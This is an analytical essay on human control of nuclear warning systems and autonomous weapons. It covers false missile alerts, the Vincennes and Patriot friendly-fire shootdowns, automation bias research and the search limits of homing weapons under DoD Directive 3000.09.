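The American system already used satellites to detect the heat of a launch and radars to track the missile afterwards. *Recent False Alerts From the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a Senate report by Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes three levels of telephone conference for assessing a warning. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 147 first-level conferences on possible threats, besides 3,703 routine ones. Four warnings reached the second level, which brought in more senior officers. None reached the third, which would have included the President.

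| Date | What the machines reported | What people checked | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A mass Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles on the screens | Whether satellites and radars had detected any launch | Six to eight minutes |
| 3 June 1980 | Two submarine missiles, more 18 seconds later, then land-based missiles | The sensors, and the displays at other command posts | Minutes to reject the warning, about half an hour to end the alert |
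| 6 June 1980 | Land-based missiles | The same | Minutes |
| 26 September 1983 | One American missile, then four more | Whether the attack made sense, and whether radar confirmed it | About five minutes to judge it false, longer for radar to confirm |

In November 1979, software for simulating an attack somehow fed its data into the live displays at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command. Ten fighters and the President's airborne command post took off, though the President was not aboard (National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012)). According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the test data ran for three minutes, and NORAD needed eight minutes to be confident that there was no attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists says NORAD needed six.

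One of these alarms nearly reached President Jimmy Carter. Odom telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to say that some 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's account dates the calls to November 1979, though Burr had earlier dated them to 1980. The alarm of 3 June 1980 began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, which better fits a first call at three.

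That June alarm started with a safeguard, the test messages that NORAD constantly sent to the other command posts to show that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and a faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD had no display showing what it was sending, so its staff could see nothing wrong when SAC telephoned. SAC's bomber crews started their engines.

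Officers rejected the warning because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were getting different numbers. The times in a Pentagon talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, suggest that the last conference ended about 30 minutes after the alert began. Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The false warnings came back, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

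Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre in September 1983 when a new satellite system reported five American missiles. The system had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket flames. Petrov did not report an attack (Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019)). He later explained that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles and that he did not trust the new system. He had to decide without radar confirmation because missiles so far away would still have been out of range of Soviet radars. He had no authority to launch anything, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

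Petrov's main reason for doubting the 1983 warning would not have applied in November 1979, when the screens showed the kind of mass attack he thought believable. Checking a second kind of sensor would have shown that all four warnings were false, but in 1983 that check was not available in the first few minutes.

### Sagan's test of two theories

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan used this history to test two theories of how organisations handle dangerous technology. High reliability theory came largely from Berkeley researchers who had studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They thought organisations could run hazardous systems very safely if leaders put safety first, built in backups, trained people well and learned from mistakes. Normal accidents theory comes from Perrow's work on tightly coupled systems. It holds that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually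 in systems that are both tightly coupled and complex, because small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw. Adding backups makes these systems even more complex.

Sagan expected the evidence from nuclear forces to support the first theory, because they had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and there had been no accidental nuclear war. He therefore searched their records for near misses, which the second theory predicts even where no disaster has followed.

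He found many. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, fired at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm was connected to other bases, and at Volk Field in Wisconsin the wrong bell rang, sending pilots to their nuclear-armed interceptors. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

The bomber that crashed at Thule in 1968 was part of a backup system. It was watching the base's warning radar so that, if contact failed, SAC could tell a broken line from a Soviet attack. Sagan pointed out that if the bomber had hit the radar and one of its bombs had exploded, it would have looked very much like the start of a war. The test messages of June 1980, which NORAD had added to make the system more dependable, were another safeguard that created a danger.

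Sagan also thought that the organisations learned poorly, because officials preferred to blame a chip or a careless operator. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* supports him, tracing the computer system's shortcomings to poor management and unsuitable machines. GAO found that the Air Force had accepted a deficient system in September 1979, two months before the first big alarm (GAO). The chip cost 46 cents, and fixing all the problems the investigations exposed cost more than $16 million (GAO).

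Officials drew a more comforting lesson. Hart and Goldwater concluded that "in a real sense the total system worked properly", because people had recognised the errors. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter in 1980 that there would be more false alerts but "no chance" of irretrievable action (Time). There is also evidence that the military learned from the errors. NORAD sent up no fighters in June 1980 and soon had a separate site for testing software. SAC's duty officers received orders to compare NORAD's warnings with direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

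Brown's "no chance" is still stronger than the record supports. Two of the officers' three reasons for doubting the June warning were that the numbers looked random and differed between command posts. If a fault had sent every post the same plausible attack data, the officers would have had only the sensors to check it against. Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the same officers would have recognised a real attack if false data had come first.

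Todd La Porte, one of the Berkeley researchers, replied in 1994 that Sagan had tested a theory nobody held. His group had described how some organisations performed unusually well, and had never claimed that good management could rule out accidents. He also doubted that the two theories were rivals. Another difficulty with Sagan's method is that he counts a false alarm that people caught as a sign of danger, while his critics count it as a sign that the safeguards work. To settle this, researchers would need to know how many safeguards remained each time and whether the same fault could have defeated them all, but much of that evidence is still secret. A Hudson Institute paper on alert forces concedes that past false alarms are not always easy to interpret.

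The absence of an accidental nuclear war is weaker evidence that the risk was low than it seems. If the risk had been a constant 4 per cent a year since 1960, the world would still have had about one chance in 15 of avoiding such a war until now. Sagan's cases show that the risk was higher than officials admitted, but they are not enough to calculate it.

### Who decides now

The two-person rule has never applied to the President. American officers must check that a nuclear order comes from the President, but nobody else has to agree to it. A study of this "sole authority", published by the Republic of Agora (2025), finds that presidents consulted their advisers but did not always follow their advice.

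In the 1980s the Soviet Union went furthest in automating part of the decision to launch. It built a system called Perimeter because it feared that an American strike would kill its leaders. If contact with the leaders was lost and nuclear weapons were exploding on Soviet soil, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles in their silos. Blair was uneasy about so much automation in the hands of so few people. But Perimeter may have reduced the risk of a mistaken launch, because a leader who trusted it to retaliate would have had less reason to fire on a doubtful warning.

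The American position on artificial intelligence dates from the Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, which promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was not a treaty, and it included no way to check whether either side complied. The following month Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear order.

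In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress that his command would use AI to speed up human decisions, but that people would keep the authority to decide. Late that year the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, although the United States and Russia voted against it. Their votes show that the two largest nuclear powers were unwilling to let the Assembly set the terms for using AI in these systems, though they do not mean that either country has abandoned human control.

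These commitments cover the decision more clearly than the information behind it. The word "informing" in the 2022 text extends the promise to warning and assessment, but the human in the loop may either examine the raw sensor data or approve a summary written by software. In June 1980 the officers could reject the warning because they could check the processed display against the sensors.

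## Supervising defences that can fire by themselves

The officers who rejected the false warning of June 1980 had several minutes to check their displays against the sensors. A warship's crew under missile attack may have less than half a minute. Navies and armies therefore built defences that can select a target and fire without an order, and assigned people to stop these systems if they make a mistake.

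Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with low-flying missiles in October 1967. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) traces modern close-in defences to the alarm this caused in other navies. One result was the American Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can track and fire at missiles automatically. It entered service around 1980, and the manufacturer had built more than 850 by 2017.

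### Seconds from the horizon

A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the waves, so the curve of the Earth hides it until it is close. In normal weather, a ship's radar can first detect it at a distance in kilometres of about

4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height)

with both heights in metres. An antenna 16 metres up can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 25.7 km. A more powerful radar would not help. Doubling the antenna's height would add about 6.8 km, which a missile at 900 metres a second covers in less than eight seconds.

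The table applies the earlier time-budget formula to assumed figures. The ship needs six seconds to establish a track and two to launch an interceptor, which then averages 1,000 metres a second. The ship must hit the missile at least 3 km away. If the crew want time for a second shot, they also need three seconds to see whether the first missed.

| Seconds | 300 m/s missile, one shot | 300 m/s missile, time for two | 900 m/s missile, one shot | 900 m/s missile, time for two |
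|---|---|---|---|---|
| From detection to first interception | 75.7 | 67.7 | 25.2 | 17.2 |
| Establishing a track | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Launch and flight of the first interceptor | 5.0 | 7.4 | 5.0 | 12.2 |
| Left for deciding | 64.7 | 54.3 | 14.2 | −1.0 |

The crew have 14 seconds to recognise a single fast missile, tell the captain and get an order. If four arrive together, the crew have three or four seconds for each. To leave time for a second shot, the ship would have to fire the first before anyone could make a decision.

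An aircraft with a radar can detect the missile from farther away. Without one, a ship's captain can gain time only by deciding earlier, which means setting the conditions for firing and turning on the automatic mode before an attack. Leaving that mode off also has risks. In May 1987 the crew of the American frigate *Stark* tracked an Iraqi jet for about an hour and chose not to engage it. Two of the jet's missiles hit the ship and killed 37 sailors. The *Stark*'s Phalanx was on stand-by and never fired.

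### From manual to automatic

Aegis is the US Navy's system for connecting a ship's radar, displays and missiles. Patriot is the US Army's main long-range air defence missile system. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes four Aegis settings in *Army of None* (2018). The Patriot and Phalanx rows draw mainly on Bode and Watts.

| System and setting | What the machine does | Who or what fires | What the crew can do |
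|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, manual | Tracks and displays aircraft and missiles | A person | Control each step |
| Aegis, semi-automatic | Also does part of the work of preparing to fire | A person | Approve or refuse each shot |
| Aegis, Auto SM | Does most of that work | A person | Approve or refuse each shot |
| Aegis, Auto-Special | Engages any track that meets conditions the crew have programmed | The computer | Stop it, or change the conditions |
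| Patriot, semi-automatic | Classifies tracks and recommends targets | A person | Approve or refuse each shot |
| Patriot, automatic | Also engages tracks it classifies as threats | The computer, once the launchers are "ready" | Stop it within seconds |
| Phalanx, automatic | Detects, tracks and engages incoming missiles | The computer | Set it to "hold fire" |

In Auto-Special, an Aegis captain can limit automatic firing to certain tracks, such as fast, low ones from one direction. The crew see tracks as symbols on large screens and can select one to read its details on a smaller display. Patriot's two operators see symbols that the computer has already labelled as aircraft or as particular kinds of missile. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who spent much of his career studying Patriot for the US Army, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the operators have "few 'decision leverage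 points'" to influence an engagement once it begins.

CNAS notes that Aegis and Patriot can quickly return to human control, which is especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby. But someone first has to notice a reason to intervene. A person supervising an automatic system has no more time to act than one who must approve each shot, and the automatic system will fire unless its supervisor stops it.

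Official assurances can obscure this difference. In 2014 a British defence minister told Parliament that a human had to authorise weapons release even for Phalanx. Authorisation could mean approving each engagement or only turning on the automatic mode.

### USS *Vincennes*, 3 July 1988

The Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the airliner's course and height, as recorded by Aegis, with what the crew reported.

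The airliner took off 27 minutes late from an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. One of its guns jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, throwing books and loose equipment around the control room.

About three minutes into the flight, an operator announced an IFF reply that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, but the airliner was sending only a civilian code. The operator had left his equipment set to the distance of the airfield, where a military aircraft on the ground may have answered. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor then checked the airline schedule but overlooked the flight, partly because the room was dark, the two airports were in different time zones and the flight was late.

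| Minutes after take-off | Distance from ship (nautical miles) | Height recorded by Aegis | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29 | 7,000 ft | Reported an approaching F-14, though one officer called out "possible COMAIR" (a commercial aircraft) |
| 5 | 20 | About 10,000 ft | Captain Will Rogers decided not to fire yet |
| 6 | 15 | About 11,000 ft | An operator soon began calling out a falling height |
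| 7 | 10 | 12,950 ft | Fired two missiles; several operators later remembered 6,000 to 8,000 ft |

The large screens did not show height. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats and relied on the air-warfare officer beside him, who passed on the reports of a descent without checking the readout in front of him. He later testified that he "had no reason to doubt them". Afterwards the ship reported shooting down an F-14 descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots. The aircraft's recorded speed was about 383 knots.

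Medical officers who studied the crew suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack reject information that does not fit. The Aegis track numbers may offer another explanation. Bode and Watts report that the airliner was first track 4474 and then 4131, and that 4474 passed to an American A-6 attack aircraft landing on a carrier. The inquiry's timeline shows that an operator briefly selected track 4474 about two minutes before the missiles hit. At that point the number belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots, almost exactly the speed the crew wrongly reported for the airliner. The match is suggestive, but the inquiry never established where the false readings came from.

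The crew's recent experience also made an attack seem likely. In the previous month, American ships in the area had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. Yet at least 1,775 commercial flights crossed the region in one week. Most were easy to identify and needed no challenge, so the challenges gave crews a misleading idea of what was in the sky. The airliner's silence was also weak evidence of hostile intent, because some warnings addressed an "Iranian F-14" on a military frequency, and those on the civilian distress frequency addressed an unknown aircraft whose crew may not have been listening.

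Senior officers disagreed about how much the false height mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack and Rogers had many other reasons for concern. The inquiry judged that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

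### Would more automation have saved the airliner?

CNAS attributes the shootdown to cognitive overload and argues that better automation for combining and processing data might have prevented it. The recordings partly support this, since they show that Aegis had the correct height throughout. A computer could have warned the crew that the aircraft they were calling a descending fighter was climbing and sending a civilian code.

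Bode and Watts argue that calling the shootdown human error hides how hard a job the system left to people. The crew had to sort through a lot of data under fire, and Aegis could not determine the type of aircraft. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* shows how quickly the press adopted the human-error explanation after the inquiry's findings leaked. Crowe cleared the crew of culpable conduct but recommended redesigning the displays to separate the crucial information and show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Navy then spent seven years studying decisions under stress and changed the Aegis displays.

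Officers on the nearby frigate *Sides* had much the same radar data but no Aegis. Their captain judged that the aircraft was no threat, and two of his crew identified it as an airliner. But the *Sides* was not fighting gunboats, and the aircraft was not flying straight at it, so the comparison does not show that Aegis was the reason the two crews reached different conclusions.

No weapon on the *Vincennes* fired by itself. One of its two Phalanx guns was out of order, and the other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on. Rogers turned the firing key for the missiles. The case supports using automation to check what people report, but it does not show that an automatic firing mode would have spared the airliner. A rule to fire at unidentified aircraft approaching from a hostile airfield could have produced the same result, even if the aircraft's height was accurate.

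### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the jet appeared to be heading for the battery. The operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, got no reply and fired.

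The British inquiry, published in 2004, found several causes. Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have, so they were broad enough to include the Tornado's descent towards its base. The Tornado's IFF had probably failed without its crew knowing. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the operators could not see the wider air picture. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the jet as it changed course.

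Two days later, a Patriot locked its radar onto an American F-16, whose pilot attacked and disabled the battery. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. By Scharre's account, the system had displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready" so that they could fire if necessary. Because the battery was in automatic mode, this allowed the computer to fire without another order.

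The operators who shot down the Tornado had approved a wrong classification. Those who shot down the F/A-18, killing its pilot, had given an order without understanding that it allowed the system to fire. Requiring a person to approve each shot might have prevented the second shootdown, but the first happened even though people made the decision to fire.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties while Iraq launched nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriots defended. If Patriot had misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile (an invented rate), it would have produced about four false warnings alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would have been wrong. The two fatal shootdowns amounted to about one per 20,000 sorties, but they were two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or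 18 per cent.

The board found that Patriot's heavily automatic operation suited a large missile attack better than this war. It also criticised IFF's performance and the poor links between air defence units. It recommended giving operators more control and a better view of other aircraft.

Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War had encouraged the Army to rely on it. Official statistics credited Patriot with destroying 79 per cent of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel. A later congressional report put the figure below 9 per cent. Meanwhile, the Army staffed Patriot crews with less experienced soldiers and trained them less. The officer who decided to fire at the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training.

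After the shootdowns, Patriot crews had to get specific permission from the Air Force's controlling authority before firing. Hawley wrote that this "took Patriot out of the fight", because there was rarely time to ask during a ballistic missile attack. The rule protected friendly aircraft but removed the defence that automatic mode was meant to provide. Crews also received slightly longer training, but Hawley thought its content changed little.

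### Has human control lost its meaning?

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems used by at least 60 states. Eleven were short-range, 11 defended wider areas, and six were designed mainly to stop ballistic missiles. In automatic mode, many of the short-range systems reportedly take about six seconds to engage a target after detecting it. Bode and Watts conclude that successive upgrades have left operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles", so human control over some decisions to fire has become meaningless.

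Bode and Watts argue that control is meaningful only if operators understand how the system chooses targets and what its weaknesses are, know what is happening around them, and can question the machine's choice. They do not think a button that stops the weapon is enough. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, had judged that systems such as Phalanx seemed acceptable because they work within tight limits, target munitions and allow human override. Bode and Watts worry that accepting such systems makes a very small human role seem normal for other weapons too.

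Besides the *Vincennes* and Patriot cases, the study examines two airliners shot down by short- or medium-range missiles. In 2014 a Buk launcher destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine and killed 298 people. The launcher was apparently operating without the separate vehicles that normally provide its command and main radar. In January 2020 an Iranian Tor battery shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran and killed the 176 people aboard. The battery's crew had about ten seconds to decide whether to fire. Iranian officials said that the crew had received warnings of cruise missiles, mistook the airliner for one and could not reach their superiors.

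These cases are better evidence that operators lacked time and information than that automatic firing caused the deaths. Nobody has established which mode the Buk was in. The Tor was probably in manual mode, because an airliner does not fly like a cruise missile and should not have met the computer's criteria for one. The F/A-18 shootdown is the only one in the study with a detailed account of a computer firing without a specific order.

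The catalogue also relies on public sources, including manufacturers' advertising, and its case studies are all failures, so it cannot show how often control fails. CNAS's favourable view of weapons with autonomous functions depends on commanders using them only in narrowly defined situations. That condition is easier to meet for Phalanx firing at a missile over open sea than for Patriot beneath thousands of friendly aircraft. Neither study separates engagements by operating mode, so neither can show how safe automatic firing has been.

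### Testing automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly. In a 1999 experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, 80 students monitored a simulated flight, some with a computer aid and some without. When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, about two-thirds followed it, even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

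Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a task closer to air defence in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice that supposedly came from either a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly wary of it. Those with a little knowledge were most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more.

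This fits the concern about the young Patriot crews, who had learned how to operate the system but not where it failed. However, the participants were members of the public and were not under attack, so the experiment cannot show how much extra training a crew would need, or whether training would still help with 14 seconds to decide.

Organisations also affect how much people trust a machine. A 2024 study by Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared Patriot with Aegis. They found that the Army had leaned towards trusting the automation, while the Navy put more emphasis on human judgment and on crews understanding how Aegis worked. People can also fail by trusting one another over a correct display, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did.

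### Recent friendly fire

On 22 December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected. The ship also fired at a second F/A-18 and narrowly missed. The ship's crew had been defending against missiles and drones from Yemen's Houthi movement, and mistook the returning jets for anti-ship missiles. The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, found that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given the information available. It also criticised the ship's training with the rest of the carrier group and the failure of others in the control room to challenge him effectively.

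A person ordered those shots; Aegis did not fire automatically. Problems with the equipment for identifying and sharing tracks contributed to the confusion. Thirty-six years after the *Vincennes*, another Aegis crew formed a false picture of the situation during an attack, and nobody corrected it in time.

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, US Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es. All six crew members survived. The announcement did not identify the weapon or its mode, so it does not show whether the weapon fired automatically.

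### Faster approval for counter-drone systems

Cheap drones are putting pressure on commanders to field new defences quickly. On 28 September 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum telling commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone systems, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site. Officials must complete legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. They may give interim approval when tests suggest the risk is low or manageable. The memo does not change the rules for using the systems in operations.

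The services also cannot repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This avoids duplicated work, but much depends on what officials count as a material change. Patriot's criteria for identifying missiles were the same over Kuwait as elsewhere, but became dangerous there because thousands of friendly aircraft were flying past. A counter-drone system that is safe at a remote base could pose a similar risk near a busy airport, even with identical software.

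## Setting limits on weapons that look for their own targets

A Phalanx crew can order the gun to hold fire, but nobody can correct a homing torpedo once aircrew have dropped it into the water. People therefore have to decide beforehand what the torpedo may attack, where and for how long it may search, and what it does if it finds nothing.

CNAS begins the American history of such weapons with Fido, an air-dropped torpedo that entered combat in May 1943. Microphones around its middle picked up the noise of a German U-boat, and the torpedo steered towards it. Aircrews dropped Fido where a U-boat had just dived, so it started its search close to a target they had seen.

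Later weapons searched farther away or for much longer. The table's running times and Harpy details come from commonly published descriptions, and the rest comes mainly from CNAS.

| Weapon | Target class | Where it looked | How long it looked | If it found nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fido, American torpedo, 1943 | Submerged submarines, by their noise | Open sea, beside a U-boat that had just dived | About 10 minutes | Circled until its battery ran down |
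| CAPTOR, American mine, 1979 | Submarines with a hostile sound signature | Deep water, within sonar range of its anchor | Up to several months | Kept its torpedo |
| Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM), early 1980s | Ships, by radar | The area the target could have reached since launch | Minutes, limited by fuel | Fell into the sea |
| Harpy, Israeli drone, 1990s | Working radars, by their transmissions | A programmed area up to about 300 miles away | Two hours or more | Reportedly destroyed itself |
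| LOCAAS, American flying weapon, tested but never fielded | Vehicles that matched a stored library, such as missile launchers | A box of 62 square miles, up to 70 miles away | Up to about 30 minutes, including the flight out | Came down when its fuel ran out |

Fido would count as semi-autonomous under current American rules because a person had chosen the U-boat. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) puts homing weapons in this class even if they find the target only after launch. For a weapon to qualify, crews must use it so that the seeker's "acquisition basket", the space it can sense, will probably contain only the chosen targets when the seeker switches on. Fido met this condition because it started close to the U-boat and ran only briefly.

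### CAPTOR and Harpy

How often a searching weapon attacks the wrong thing depends mainly on how many wrong things it meets:

expected wrong matches = area searched × non-targets per unit of area × share of non-targets that it mistakes for targets

CAPTOR was a torpedo in a capsule anchored to the ocean floor. Its sonar listened for submarines and ignored surface ships. When it recognised a hostile submarine, it released the torpedo without human approval. It could wait for months, far longer than any other weapon in the table, yet CNAS judges its risk of hitting the wrong target "extremely low".

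The setting explains most of this. There are no civilian objects in the deep water where CAPTOR listened, so the middle term of the formula was close to zero and even a mediocre sonar would rarely have led to a fatal mistake. Friendly and allied submarines were still at risk, but their crews were supposed to know where the minefields were and stay away. That safeguard depended on the right people receiving the right information, which did not happen over northern Iraq in 1994. The US Navy retired CAPTOR without using it in a war, so the case for its safety rests on reasoning about the setting rather than on combat experience.

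Harpy searches over land, where there are many more civilian objects, but hardly any of them transmit like an air defence radar. Limiting Harpy to these radars therefore provides much of the protection against mistaken attacks on civilian objects that the deep ocean provided for CAPTOR. However, Harpy can sense a radar's transmissions but not a block of flats beside the radar. Someone has to consider those flats before launch, possibly without knowing which radar Harpy will find.

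In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre compares Harpy with HARM, an American missile that also homes on radars. HARM flies for about four and a half minutes and Harpy for more than two and a half hours. A pilot firing HARM normally has a particular radar in mind, because the missile has no time to search for another. A commander launching Harpy needs only to suspect that a radar is in the area.

### How a search area grows

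A TASM crew fired at a ship whose rough position they knew. The missile flew out along the ship's bearing, and if it detected nothing at the end, it began a radar search of everywhere the ship could have gone since it was last sighted. As in the Scud hunt, this is a circle whose area grows with the square of the time elapsed.

Tomahawks fly at about 480 knots. The table shows the search for a ship that can travel at 30 knots, assuming one merchant ship per 100 square nautical miles and a radar that misidentifies 2 per cent of merchant ships as the target. The shipping density and the error rate are invented. The last column gives the chance that the radar would misidentify at least one merchant ship if it checked them all.

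| Time since last sighting | Distance the missile flies | Farthest the ship can go | Area to search | Merchant ships in the area | Chance of a wrong match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 120 nautical miles | 7.5 nautical miles | 177 square nautical miles | about 2 | 3.5% |
| 30 minutes | 240 nautical miles | 15 nautical miles | 707 square nautical miles | about 7 | 13% |

A better radar would help, but it would need to make a quarter as many mistakes to keep the risk at 30 minutes as low as it was at 15.

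Commanders can also shrink the search area. If they know the ship's course to within 30 degrees on either side, the missile has to search only a sixth of the circle. A missile that flies twice as fast needs to search only a quarter of the area. An aircraft that keeps the ship in view and passes on its position removes most of the need to search, as long as the aircraft survives and its radio works.

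### Why the Pentagon turned down LOCAAS

The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) grew out of the hunt for Iraqi Scud launchers in 1991. It was meant to fly to an area where a launcher might be hiding, compare the vehicles it found with those in its library, and attack any that matched.

LOCAAS's 62-square-mile search box was small for that job. A launcher moving half a mile a minute, as the Scud crews could, might be anywhere in an area that size within nine minutes. If LOCAAS took 20 minutes to fly 70 miles, the launcher could by then be anywhere in 314 square miles, and searching that whole area would take about five weapons.

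Suppose that LOCAAS mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a launcher, always recognises a real launcher and attacks the first match it finds. (These figures are also invented, and the table assumes that each mistake is independent.)

| Setting | Civilian vehicles per square mile | Vehicles in the box | Chance of attacking one if a launcher is there | Chance if no launcher is there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
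| Desert | 0.1 | about 6 | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Farmland with roads | 5 | 310 | 14% | 27% |
| Edge of a town | 50 | 3,100 | 69% | 96% |

The same weapon is fairly safe in the desert but almost certain to hit a civilian vehicle on the edge of a town if there is no launcher to find. The risk is higher without a launcher because finding one would end the search early, so bad intelligence makes the weapon more dangerous as well as useless. If a commander sent five weapons over farmland to cover the whole 314 square miles and only one of their search boxes contained the launcher, the chance of hitting at least one civilian vehicle would be about 75 per cent.

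For the risk in an empty farmland box to fall to 1 per cent, LOCAAS could mistake no more than one civilian vehicle in about 31,000 for a target. To be 95 per cent confident that it met this limit, testers would have to show it more than 90,000 civilian vehicles without an error, and the result would apply only to the kinds of vehicle they tested. Mistakes also come in groups, because software that takes one fuel tanker for a launcher, as pilots did in 1991, will probably do the same with the next.

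This helps explain why LOCAAS worried Pentagon leaders even though it passed its tests. They thought the danger grew as the weapon searched a wider area or searched for longer. A longer search adds risk even if the area stays the same, because new vehicles can drive in and the commander's knowledge of who is there goes out of date. CNAS gives no error rate for LOCAAS, so outsiders cannot check whether the leaders judged the risk correctly.

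A data link would have let a person check each match before LOCAAS attacked. According to CNAS, it would also have made the weapon more expensive and introduced new weaknesses. If an enemy had jammed the link, for example, LOCAAS would have had to either abort or continue without human review.

### Must someone always be able to stop the weapon?

Some advocates of "meaningful" human control want a person to be able to stop a weapon at every step of an attack. In the CNAS paper, Robert Work objects by citing the CBU-105, a guided bomb that American aircraft used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It releases 40 small "skeets" over a group of vehicles, and each skeet finds and attacks a vehicle by itself within seconds. Meeting the advocates' demand would take 40 people to watch the skeets, and Work thinks a rule requiring this might push commanders back to unguided weapons that kill more civilians.

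His example is convincing for skeets but not for LOCAAS. A CBU-105 covers an area of about 1,500 by 500 feet around vehicles that a person has already chosen. With five civilian vehicles per square mile, an area that size would contain one only about 13 per cent of the time. The LOCAAS box is more than 2,000 times larger. Its search lasts minutes, so one person could have time to check a picture of the target before the attack. The practical obstacle for LOCAAS was the link, not the number of operators.

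Work accepts that commanders need limits on area and time. He also wants anyone who authorises a weapon that looks for its own targets to know how it performs, what the target is and whether civilians are present. If a step in the attack is uncertain, he holds the people who started the attack responsible for that uncertainty.

### From design limits to Directive 3000.09

By 2009 weapon designers were asking the Pentagon how much autonomy it would allow. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which gives the Pentagon scientific advice, told it to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions", as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 that November.

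In 2012 the directive's rule on when a weapon must break off an attack or ask an operator covered only time. The 2023 revision added "geographic area" and other relevant environmental and operational constraints, though Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the revision, called it "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Both time and area limits matter for a weapon like LOCAAS, which could finish on time but still fly out of the desert into a town.

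The rule sets no limit in minutes or square miles, so a commander who intends a two-hour search of a whole valley can comply. A weapon without a data link cannot receive further instructions from its operator, so it has to end the attack by itself. Over the sea it can crash, but over land it also needs a way to make its warhead safe.

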